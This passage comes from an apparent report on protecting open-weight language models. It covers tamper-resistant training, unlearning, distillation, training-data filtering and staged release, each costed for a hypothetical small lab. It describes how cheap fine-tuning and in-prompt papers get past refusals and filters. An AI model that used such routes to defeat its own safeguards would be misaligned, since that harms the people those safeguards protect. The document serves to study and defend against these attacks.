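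| Hacking | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 25% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 78% |

On these averages, TAR is a large improvement, but some attacks still succeeded, and an attacker needs only one that works. TAR improved refusals much less. After fine-tuning, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR, compared with 72.5% with plain refusal training.

It also made the model worse at other tasks. Scores on unrelated MMLU subjects fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and the refusal version's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. A small lab that accepted such a loss would have little reason to release the model, since people could download a better one of the same size.

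Tamirisa and colleagues give the length of training in steps, so estimating the cost for a larger model takes some guesswork. If each round simulates four attacks and each step processes 16,000 tokens, training takes 192,000 steps and about 3 billion tokens. A 30-billion-parameter model would then need nearly 800 H100-hours, or about $2,000, assuming the copying halves the chips' usual efficiency. Three attempts in each of three subjects would cost about $18,000.

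### TamperBench

The inventors of a defence usually also choose the attacks used to test it, so outside tests are more informative. The largest comparison so far, *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. Two kinds are harmless fine-tuning that might weaken refusals by accident, six are fine-tuning with harmful intent, and one alters the model's activations while it runs. An automatic search tried 40 settings for each pairing of a model and a kind of tampering, about 7,500 trials in all.

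They scored the results with StrongREJECT, the refusal test that Thinking Machines used on Inkling. A second model reads each answer and records whether it is a refusal (*r* = 1 if so, otherwise 0). It also marks the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) it is. The marks combine as follows:

score = (1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) ÷ 8

The score ranges from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a detailed, fully convincing answer. After malicious tampering, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused about 10% of requests and averaged 4.82 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness, for an overall score of about 0.85. Because nobody checks whether the answers are correct, a high score shows that a model will try to help with harmful requests in detail, but not that the help would work.

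Hossain and colleagues counted a trial only if the model kept most of its general ability. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, could fall by at most 10% of its starting value, so a model that began at 45% could not fall below 40.5%. Without this cap, the search would pick models that comply with every request but are too damaged to be useful. When they removed the cap, one model's score fell from 59% to 18%.

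All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 0.86 to 0.90. Smaller models scored lower, mostly because they wrote worse answers rather than because they refused more often. In a smaller trial, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters scored 0.88 and 0.93, so there is no reason to expect the invented lab's model to be more resistant.

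Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with special defences, including circuit breaking and TAR. Hossain and colleagues used the weights that the defences' inventors had published. Three members of the team had helped to create two of these defences, so they had no obvious motive to make them fail. After tampering, the model with circuit breaking refused about as often as the undefended model. TAR did best, with a worst case of about 0.76 instead of 0.88, and it still refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious tampering, compared with 10% for the undefended model.

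TAR's result looks less impressive given its MMLU-Pro score of 18%, against 45% for the undefended model. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but more lenient marking raised the score only to 24%. The cap is relative to each model's own starting point, so the tampered TAR model had very little ability to preserve.

The team also applied seven published defences to three models, using the inventors' recommended settings. Four of the defences made almost no difference against malicious fine-tuning on the two models that already had instruction training. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 10% and still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or more. The seventh, TAR, helped slightly on one model and not at all on the other two.

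### Claimed and tested resistance

TamperBench's results fit a pattern Casper and colleagues found across the field. Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last several hundred steps.

Part of this gap may come from a difference in units. If each step processes 16 examples, 300 steps use 4,800 examples, so the two claims would be fairly close. Hossain and colleagues describe both figures as steps, which makes the gap look larger than Casper and colleagues' wording supports.

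But the units aren't why TAR looked strong in one study and weak in the other. Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, reported an average over about two dozen attacks, whereas Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful settings and reported the worst result. The worst case is more relevant to open weights, because an attacker who fails can change the settings and try again at no risk. Defences also tend to work best against attacks like those they were trained on. Tamirisa and colleagues found this limitation in TAR, although they thought later work could easily fix it.

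When a method withstands long fine-tuning, the model usually loses much of its general knowledge and fluency, according to Casper and colleagues. A lab reading about a new defence should therefore look for its worst result under attacks designed by people other than its developers, and for the model's general scores after the defence was added. Research on the problem continued in mid-2026 with *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* and *A Few Steps Further*, which examines why defences erode as hostile training goes on.

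### Why the knowledge comes back

The leading explanation is that training after pretraining hides knowledge without removing it. Such training adjusts the weights until the model's answers look right, and it can do this without erasing what the model learned earlier. Somebody who fine-tunes the model again only has to uncover that knowledge, which is much quicker than teaching it.

The speed of recovery supports this. Fewer than 100 examples can hardly teach a model the answers to 1,273 biology questions, so the model must already have had most of that knowledge. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reviews earlier work that reached the same conclusion.

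The best evidence comes from *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), in which Lee, Foote and colleagues set up an experiment where they knew exactly what each model had learned. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both English and Korean text until the two behaved almost identically. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model appeared to have forgotten Korean.

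Lee and colleagues then trained both models on Korean. The bilingual model learned it far faster than the English-only model. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same English-only outputs, was as slow as the English-only model. The bilingual model's advantage therefore came from its old weights, which had been only slightly adjusted, and not from the copying. The researchers got the same result with arithmetic, where the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

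These models had only about 100 million parameters, and Korean is a much larger and more separate body of knowledge than virology. Still, the experiment shows that no test of a model's answers can prove that the knowledge is gone, because two models can answer alike but differ greatly in what they will relearn. It also explains how Li and colleagues could find almost no trace of the knowledge in an unlearned model's activations and still see it return with fine-tuning.

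### Distillation after unlearning

The third model suggests that a lab can fix this by training a new model, from random weights, to copy the outputs of the one that went through unlearning. The new model learns the visible behaviour but not the hidden knowledge. Lee and colleagues tested this with three unlearning methods, including RMU. With each method, the new model relearned the forgotten subject much more slowly, and sometimes nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen it.

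Training a new model from nothing is expensive, so they also tried a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it. With *N* standing for random noise, the damaged weights are:

damaged weights = (1 − *α*) × unlearned weights + *α* × *β* × *N*

If *α* is 0, nothing changes, and if *α* and *β* are both 1, the model is back to random weights. The lab then trains the damaged model to copy the unlearned one until it works properly again. More damage gives more protection but takes longer to repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. It required labeling only 0.01% of the pretraining data as dangerous or safe.

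For the invented lab, 60% to 80% of the pretraining bill is $1.1 million to $1.5 million, at least eleven times its whole safety budget. This estimate is probably too low, because Lee and colleagues count only training steps, and the lab also has to run the unlearned model at every step to produce the outputs for copying. That adds about a third by the rule of six, which uses up between half and all of the saving over training again.

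A short version of UNDO is affordable, but its results are less convincing. Lee and colleagues tested it on the WMDP questions with a 2-billion-parameter Google model, which they repaired with text amounting to only 0.015% of its original training data. The invented lab could do the same for about $400. UNDO made the model slower to relearn the dangerous material but lowered its MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the short repair, and nobody has shown how much longer the repair would need to be for a 30-billion-parameter model.

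A lab should still use this method if it already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run, as many developers do. If it applies unlearning to the large model before distilling it, the small model gets the protection at almost no extra cost. The large model would still contain the hidden knowledge, so the lab would have to keep those weights private.

### Erosion by harmless fine-tuning

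Most people who fine-tune a small lab's model will want it to do ordinary tasks, such as summarising contracts or answering customers in Portuguese. Fine-tuning for these tasks can unintentionally weaken the model's refusals, and the person doing it may never find out.

In TamperBench, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. The search kept the most harmful of 40 settings here too, so a typical user would probably see a smaller effect. CRL, a defence related to circuit breaking, reduced the score after harmless fine-tuning to 0.26 but was almost useless against deliberate attacks.

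Defences also did better when the training data was only slightly contaminated. Hossain and colleagues tested a weak attack of at most 64 steps with 2% harmful examples, as might happen if a company trained on customer messages without reading them all. A defence called Booster, with settings tuned for this attack, reduced the score of one 8-billion-parameter model from 0.56 to 0.07. On another model, it reduced the score only from 0.56 to 0.41, so a lab would have to test it on its own model before relying on it. Against a full-strength attack, the score stayed at 0.82 or higher whatever the settings.

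A small lab can cheaply check whether fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals by training copies on two or three ordinary datasets, such as medical notes and customer service chats, and repeating the test of willingness to comply with harmful requests. If refusals drop sharply, the lab can add more varied refusal examples and try again. It can also publish those examples so that companies that want a safe product can mix them into their own training data.

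### What the invented lab should buy

None of these methods will stop a determined person who has the weights, but they still protect people who use the model as published, including the customers of companies that host it. A teenager who asks an unmodified model for help with self-harm is better off if it responds with care, even if someone else can make a copy that doesn't. Refusals also deter casual misuse by people who would act on an easy answer but won't look for a modified version. This deterrent weakens if a version without refusals becomes popular.

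| Practice | Most it should cost | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | $5,500 | Yes |
| Circuit breaking | $500 | Yes, unless it makes the model refuse too many ordinary requests |
| Check for erosion by harmless fine-tuning | $500 | Yes |
| RMU | $500 | Probably not |
| TAR | $18,000 | No |
| Full distillation after unlearning | $1.1 million to $1.5 million, plus the cost of running the unlearned model | No |

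RMU is the hardest method to decide on. It costs very little and would give the published version some protection if a prompt got past the refusals. But circuit breaking already provides much of that protection, and RMU removes knowledge that is useful to biologists and security staff, while fine-tuning mostly undoes its benefit. It makes more sense for a lab that builds on someone else's model and couldn't control what the model learned. TAR is easier to reject. Even if it were free, the loss of general ability would rule it out for a model whose main selling point is that it's useful for its size.

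The three practices worth buying cost $6,500 in total. After paying for those and the $38,000 of testing, the lab has about $55,000 left. It could spend some of that on filtering its training data, which lasts better because the model never learns the dangerous material.

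## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training text before pretraining begins. An attacker who later fine-tunes the model has to teach it the subject rather than uncover what it already learned. A lab has to pay for filtering months before it has a finished model to test, and can't add it later without retraining the model.

The most thorough public test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), in which EleutherAI and AISI trained a series of language models that differed only in how their training data was filtered. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from English web pages, and the last 50 billion had a larger share of scientific papers and worked instructions. The filters targeted the biology covered by the WMDP questions.

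### A word list, then a classifier

The full filter works in four steps:

1. A large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads 15,231 papers that experts have marked as close to dangerous biology, and extracts technical terms. The team keeps a term only if marked papers account for at least 40% of its appearances in a collection that also includes general biology. This leaves 6,178 terms.
2. A program searches every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two go straight into the training data. About 92% of the web pages pass here.
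3. A classifier reads the rest in chunks and gives each chunk a score from 0 to 1. It is a small language model, ModernBERT-Large, fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. Some of these are marked papers rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, because dangerous knowledge doesn't appear only in journals.
4. The program removes a document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

As a rule:

remove a document if (listed terms ≥ 2) and (highest chunk score > 0.0105)

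A threshold of about 1% is very strict, because O'Brien and colleagues preferred losing harmless documents to keeping dangerous ones. The word list is even less selective. On their test sets it caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were targets. A random sample of its terms includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly". With the classifier's threshold at 0.5, the full filter removed only 0.94% of web pages, so nearly nine in ten of the pages that the list flagged scored below 0.5.

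The team also tried the word list alone, deleting everything it flagged. They trained all the models on the same number of tokens, so the training runs with filtered data repeated a little of the remaining text.

| Filter | Documents removed (web pages, final stage) | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
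| Word list alone | 8.4%, 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list for web pages, full filter for the final stage | 8.4%, 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Random guessing scores 25% on both biology tests. The first test leaves out 405 WMDP questions that three other models answered correctly without seeing the question. On the full set, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The second test never shows the model the options together. Instead, the testers record which answer the model assigns the highest probability.

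When the answer options were hidden, the filtered model scored about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, filtering removed only about half of the model's margin above guessing, so either some knowledge got through the filter or the model is good at spotting plausible answers. General ability barely changed, and a difference of one or two points between single training runs may be luck. The unfiltered model was also weak. The team stopped training it once it scored above 50% on the full biology set, whereas Yi-34B scored 76% before unlearning.

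### What "resistant" means in money

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 marked papers in two passes, for a total of about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards applied after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' biology scores, though it quickly undid circuit breaking. The Wikipedia result may matter more to a small lab, because most people who fine-tune its model will mean no harm.

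The attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours, which would cost $85 at $2.50 an hour. That total probably covers all four attack runs. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one run with 6.9 billion parameters and 305 million tokens needs about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. An H100 completes that in roughly nine hours, so four runs would take about 35 hours, close to the 34 chip-hours used. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) interpret the figure the same way in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, and estimate that one run costs $50, assuming $5 an hour for an H200.

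They also treat 305 million tokens as enough to restore the lost ability, whereas O'Brien and colleagues say the models withstood that amount. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, an attacker would have to pay at least $50. That still isn't much, and they acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands more for very little.

O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle for an attacker to be getting the data. Based on what WMDP cost to make, they estimate that a good set of dangerous texts could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. That argument is weaker for the attack they ran, because the marked papers came from PubMed, a public database, and an attacker would pay only for choosing them. A filter also picks out dangerous texts, so a lab that publishes its word list and classifier makes that choice easier. O'Brien and colleagues published their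 code but not the documents they removed.

The computing needed to train the filtered knowledge back into a model costs too little to deter anyone. Filtering stops people who would strip out a model's refusals in an afternoon and expect it to know virology, and it also prevents accidents. It won't stop a competent team that can assemble several hundred million tokens of relevant papers.

### What filtering costs

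O'Brien and colleagues report that building and running the full filter took 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training the model. The share was much larger when measured in chip-hours. The filtering run used 80 H100s for a day and a half, which is 2,880 chip-hours, or 18% of the 15,632 needed to train one model. It cost $7,200.

The likely explanation is that the chips were idle most of the time. If the run only filtered documents, each chip averaged about 7 trillion operations a second, less than 1% of its rated speed. The word search runs on ordinary processors, and feeding the roughly 43 million flagged documents to a small classifier is slow unless somebody tunes the process. CoreWeave, a cloud company, donated the chips, so the team had little reason to tune it.

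The hypothetical lab trains on 6 trillion tokens, 10.9 times as many. Multiplying the whole $7,200 cost by 10.9 gives about $79,000, more than the $55,000 the lab has left. This assumes every part of the cost grows in proportion to the amount of text, the word list flags the same share of documents, and the chips sit idle for the same share of the time.

The first assumption is wrong because about 70% of the operations went on labelling examples, rewriting some of them and training the classifier, which a lab does only once, however much text it has. The lab can change the last assumption.

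| Part of the work | Operations for Deep Ignorance | Operations for the invented lab |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling, rewriting and training the classifier | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Running the classifier on flagged documents | 0.8 × 10²⁰ | 8.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Total | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 10.2 × 10²⁰ |

At a cautious 10% of the H100's rated speed, the lab's total takes about 2,900 chip-hours and costs $7,200, which matches the original bill only by coincidence. This is under 0.1% of pretraining, because the cost of filtering text doesn't depend on the size of the model trained on it.

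The word search is cheap, at about $330 for six trillion tokens (about 24 terabytes). This assumes that a processor core searches only one megabyte a second and costs 5 cents an hour, so the search takes about 6,700 core-hours.

The real price is therefore between $7,500 and $79,000, depending mostly on how well the software is engineered. The lab can narrow this range by timing the classifier on 1% of its text, which should cost about $60 if the software is efficient and nearly $800 if it isn't. If the classifier is too slow and nobody can speed it up, the lab can filter the web pages with the word list alone and use the classifier only on the much smaller final training stage. That combination did as well as any in Deep Ignorance, but it also removes a lot of harmless biology, which would be a drawback for a lab selling to hospitals.

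### Filtering tokens instead of documents

If a gardening article contains one paragraph on pathogens, a document filter must either delete the whole article or keep that paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. They tried two versions, neither of which trains the model to predict the unwanted tokens. The first leaves those tokens in the model's input, while the second replaces them with a blank marker.

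One study used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology intact. Its models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, too small to show any real ability with weapons. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering out individual tokens did less damage to biology than filtering out whole documents.

They express the effect as a slowdown:

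slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with blanked-out tokens. The token-filtered model predicted medical text no better than an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute, and it did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filter.

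The slowdown applies to the model before anyone attacks it. Filtering's advantage was much smaller under fine-tuning. With tokens blanked out, the largest model withstood fine-tuning 13 times as long as with RMU, the standard unlearning method, but with document filtering it lasted only 1.5 times as long. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger, tenfold advantage for document filters over safeguards like RMU.

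Document filtering also made it harder to teach a model which questions to refuse. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The model with blanked-out tokens learned the difference better than an unfiltered model did. A lab that filters documents should therefore check how often its model refuses harmless prompts when it adds refusal training.

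Token filtering costs more because the classifier has to judge every token. Rathi and Radford's classifier combines two models of 224 million parameters, one reading forwards and one backwards. Running both over 6 trillion tokens takes about 5.4 × 10²¹ operations, which costs $38,000 if the hardware runs at 10% of its rated speed. Applying the classifier only to documents flagged by a word list would cut that to about $3,200, if those documents are of average length. This looks like a sensible compromise, but nobody has tested it. The lab would also need token-level labels for dangerous biology. Rathi and Radford found that training the token classifier on labels for whole sentences or documents works nearly as well, which makes the job more realistic for a team of twenty.

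### Protein models

Small biology models, one of the hard cases for the definition of mid-capability, have their own version of this problem. A protein language model, for example, learns from sequences of amino acids instead of words. Developers already filter the training data for biology models. Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's excludes many viral proteins.

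To see how long the effect of filtering lasts, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering clearly worked at first, making the models worse at predicting viral proteins while hardly affecting their predictions for other proteins. The gap grew with model size. In the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations by 0.12, and most of that drop came from a single family, the retroviruses.

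Then they fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral sequences they had removed. Even the largest model matched its unfiltered counterpart at predicting viral proteins after 12 to 20 H100-hours. They estimate the cost at $47 to $79; at the invented lab's rate it would be $30 to $50. Getting the data is no obstacle, since the sequences are in public databases and already labelled by virus.

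A lab that publishes a protein model therefore can't rely on filtering alone, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the model or to the most sensitive sequences. One result supports controlling the data, because removing some viral families mostly affected performance on only those families, so the models did not generalise to the missing viruses from related ones. The study's tests measure performance on viral proteins, and no benchmark yet measures the ability of models of this kind to do harm.

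### DETER: suppression during pretraining

A filter leaves the lab with a pile of unwanted documents. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use part of that pile as training material in reverse. Again the stand-in subject is medicine. They remove the most medical fifth of the text, measured in tokens, and pretrain on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they take one step on the most medical documents they removed:

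ordinary step: minimise −ln *p*(next token), on the filtered text

suppression step: minimise +ln *p*(next token), on the removed medical text

An ordinary step makes the correct next token more likely, while a suppression step makes it less likely. Applying suppression steps to a finished model tends to damage all of its abilities, but here the 50 ordinary steps between suppression steps repair most of that damage.

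They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed and counted the tokens it took to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results for models with 1.03 billion parameters:

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
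| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | 2.09 million | 20 times |

Suppression's advantage over filtering was 3-fold in the smallest model, which had 113 million parameters, and grew with model size. Suppression hardly affected general text but did some harm to biology, the closest subject meant to be kept. Longer attacks also removed part of its advantage. On medical exam questions, the suppressed model ended up level with the token-filtered one.

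After a twentyfold increase, the amount of fine-tuning is still small in absolute terms, as Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge. By the rule of six, fine-tuning this model on 2.09 million tokens takes about half a minute on an H100 and costs 2 cents.

### Why the figures differ so much

The 305 million tokens in Deep Ignorance are 146 times DETER's 2.09 million and about 3,000 times what document filtering alone, the simplest filter, withstood in the DETER study. Most of the difference probably comes from how the researchers measured the filters' strength.

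| Study | Model | Subject removed | When the count stops | Fine-tuning tokens | Computing cost of one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology close to weapons | After a fixed amount, with the model still resisting | 305 million | About $22 |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion, proteins | All viral proteins and similar ones | When it predicts viral proteins as well as an unfiltered model | 0.8 to 1.3 billion | $30 to $50 |
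| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | 1.03 billion | Medicine | When it predicts medical papers as well as an unfiltered model | 0.10 million | About a tenth of a cent |
| Glarou and Jaggi, DETER | 1.03 billion | Medicine | As above | 2.09 million | About 2 cents |

All the costs assume a price of $2.50 an hour. The two studies differ most in what they count as recovery. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer specialist questions. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted the next token of a medical paper, which depends heavily on style, such as how abstracts begin, how authors report a dose, and which words follow "patients with". A model can pick this up from a few hundred papers without learning much medicine. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so the filtered model needed only a little training on PubMed to match it at predicting medical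 text.

Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had also seen only about 20 billion tokens, which makes its performance easy to match. As a share of pretraining, 2.09 million tokens is 0.010% and 305 million is 0.055%, so the gap shrinks from 146-fold to about 5-fold. Medicine is a much broader subject than the biology of weapons, and more of it remains in the pages a filter keeps.

The studies also used different attacks. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate that restored the model fastest, while O'Brien and colleagues describe four runs at a single learning rate and warn that better attacks probably exist. TAR's results in TamperBench showed that searching for the worst case can change the conclusion about whether a defence works. A lab can compare methods within each study, but it shouldn't compare token counts across studies or quote one as the strength of its own filter.

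### Where filtering fails

Filtering can't stop a model from using a paper in the prompt, and circuit breaking prevents this only until somebody fine-tunes the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, and fine-tuning combined with the abstracts defeated every defence in the study. The team replies that somebody who can find the right paper could read it without a model. That holds for a single fact in an abstract, but is less convincing for an agent that searches, reads fifty papers and combines their findings.

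The researchers also taught the models false biology, using papers that another model had rewritten with errors. This did not clearly improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores on the biology tests, so a small lab can skip it.

gpt-oss is a more worrying case. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's own study as finding that filtering the model's training data was ineffective. Outsiders can't tell why, because developers seldom publish how much they removed or how they checked it. The filter may have been too narrow, or a model trained with more than a hundred times the compute used in Deep Ignorance may learn a subject from the little that gets through. Rathi and Radford raise the second possibility, although in their own experiments, on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filters worked better as models grew.

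The filter could still let through a large amount of dangerous text. If 1% of the hypothetical lab's 6 trillion tokens cover the dangerous subject and the word list misses 2% of those, 1.2 billion tokens get through, four times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their models. The missed documents are presumably the least technical ones, which helps. But the 98% catch rate comes from test documents much like those used to build the list, and the training text was in English. A lab that trains on forty languages would need terms in all of them.

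Filtering is better at removing facts than attitudes. Removing toxic text doesn't reliably make a model polite, and in two studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, it sometimes made models easier to trick into bad behaviour. They suspect that a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or agree to a harmful request, so there is no small set of documents whose removal would prevent it. If so, filtering would do little to prevent manipulation or loss of control.

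Hacking is a different problem because the knowledge is precise but widely useful. The text that explains how to exploit a memory error also explains how to fix it, so removing it would probably make the model a worse programming assistant. Casper and colleagues treat this as an open question. They also cite evidence that filtering is less durable for very narrow scientific topics than for whole fields, which fits what happened with the viral proteins.

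A lab that starts from somebody else's model can't filter the data that model was originally trained on, but it can look for a base model whose developer filtered the data and published how. It can also use the word list to filter its own fine-tuning data, so that it doesn't put the knowledge back by accident.

### A filter for the invented lab

The argument against paying for a filter is that an unfiltered model may add little marginal risk, because stronger open-weight models may already contain the same biology knowledge. Filtering still has two advantages at this price. Its effects survive harmless fine-tuning, which often weakens refusals. It also lowers the model's biology score even after someone removes the refusals, which makes it easier for the lab to show that its model trails the reference model in the domain that worries people most.

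| Item | Most it should cost |
|---|---|
| Word search on ordinary processors | $500 |
| Building and running the classifier | $7,500 |
| Two days of a biology specialist, to check the word list and a sample of decisions | $3,000 |
| Four small pilot models, two with the filter and two without | $1,000 |
| Total | $12,000 |

The pilots help the lab catch expensive mistakes early. Casper and colleagues point out that a lab may not discover a bad filter until the end of a long training run. Fixing it means training again, which would cost another $1.9 million. A pilot the size of Deep Ignorance's models would cost about $39,000, and one with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens costs about $210. The smaller pilot can't answer WMDP questions, but the lab can compare how well versions trained on filtered and unfiltered data predict held-out virology papers, and if there is hardly any difference,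 the filter isn't working.

DETER adds about 2% to pretraining compute, which would cost this lab $38,000. Nobody has tried it on a model above about a billion parameters or on truly dangerous knowledge, and a failure would damage the one model the lab can afford to train. The lab should wait for larger tests before using it. After paying for document filtering and the circuit breaking it has already bought, the lab has about $43,000 left.

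## Staged release and gated access

Besides testing and changing the model, a lab can decide who gets access and when. In a staged release, it widens access in steps and decides at each step whether to go on. The order matters because a lab can open a closed model at any time but can't withdraw the weights once they are public (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*).

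The lab loses control of the model when it publishes the weights, however many stages came before. An earlier stage has lasting benefit only if the lab learns from it and fixes problems, or if defenders use the extra time to prepare.

### The ladder of access

A lab that keeps the weights on its own machines can monitor use, limit its rate, close accounts, and fix or retire the model (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026). The table shows how these controls diminish as access widens.

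| Stage | What the lab learns | What it can still reverse | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tester group | How the model holds up when skilled people try to break it | Everything except what the testers have already seen | A chip or two, and the testers' fees |
| Monitored public service | What ordinary people ask for, and which answers go wrong | It can change or withdraw the model for everyone at once | Chips for the whole trial, and staff to watch the logs |
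| Hosted fine-tuning | What people want to turn the model into, and whether its refusals survive | It can delete the modified versions and close accounts | About $10 of chip time for a small job, plus a lot of engineering |
| Weights for vetted researchers | How the model works inside, and what tampering does to it | It can refuse new applicants, but existing copies stay out | Checks and paperwork for each recipient |
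| Public weights | Download counts, and whatever people choose to publish | Almost nothing | Close to zero |

With hosted fine-tuning, users train the model on their own examples but never receive the weights. Casper and colleagues note that a lab using this as a step towards open weights will usually not want to restrict the training examples, because it wants to see realistic misuse. Without restrictions, users have little reason to disguise what they are doing, but the lab may briefly host some unpleasant models.

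A lab loses the most control when it gives vetted researchers the weights, which is one stage earlier than many people would expect. It can instead use sandboxes, as Özcan and colleagues suggest, where researchers work with a model on machines that don't let them take the weights away. A lab can also stop permanently before the final stage. DeepSeek approves its hosted service and its downloads separately, according to ChinaTechNews, so it can approve a model for hosting but not for download.

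### GPT-2 and LLaMA

The best-known staged release is GPT-2's. OpenAI published the language model in four sizes over nine months in 2019, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI staged the release by model size rather than by access, and it could hold back the larger versions but could not take back any it had published.

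When OpenAI released the last and largest version of GPT-2, it reported that researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the models. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. Doubling the size from 774 million parameters had added only 0.19 points, which OpenAI said made it more inclined to release the largest model. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but did not consider it accurate enough to use alone.

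All of this came from deliberate experiments, and watching for misuse revealed much less. After nine months, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The delay was also becoming less useful, since other groups had released larger language models by then. OpenAI kept to its schedule mainly to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned whether "all the fanfare was warranted".

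Some developers still set access by model size. *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026) describes a model family in which anyone can download the smallest version, while the versions with 10 and 27 billion parameters are available only under licence or through the developer's service.

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers it approved case by case, according to CyberScoop. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that somebody posted a link to the full model on the forum 4chan on 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests. That June, the two leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law wrote to Meta that it should have expected the leak. They asked how many researchers it had approved and whether it had considered a hosted service or a sandbox.

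Their letter also mentions Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers built on LLaMA and took offline soon after launch because it gave false and troubling answers. Stanford could do this because it was running the chatbot itself, but Meta could not withdraw LLaMA in the same way.

Vetting fails easily because one leak is enough. If each of *n* recipients has an independent chance *q* of leaking the weights, then:

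chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If 50 recipients each have a 99% chance of being trustworthy, there is a 39% chance that at least one is untrustworthy. Özcan and colleagues point to medical databases such as UK Biobank, which check their users and hold them to security standards, as a model for better gated access. Stricter checks lower the chance that any given recipient is untrustworthy, but a lab of twenty people can probably manage them for only a handful of recipients.

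Hosted models can leak too. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the service began. For a lab that meant to publish anyway, a leak mostly ends the trial early, but it does real damage if the trial would have shown that the lab shouldn't publish.

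### Thinking Machines' stages

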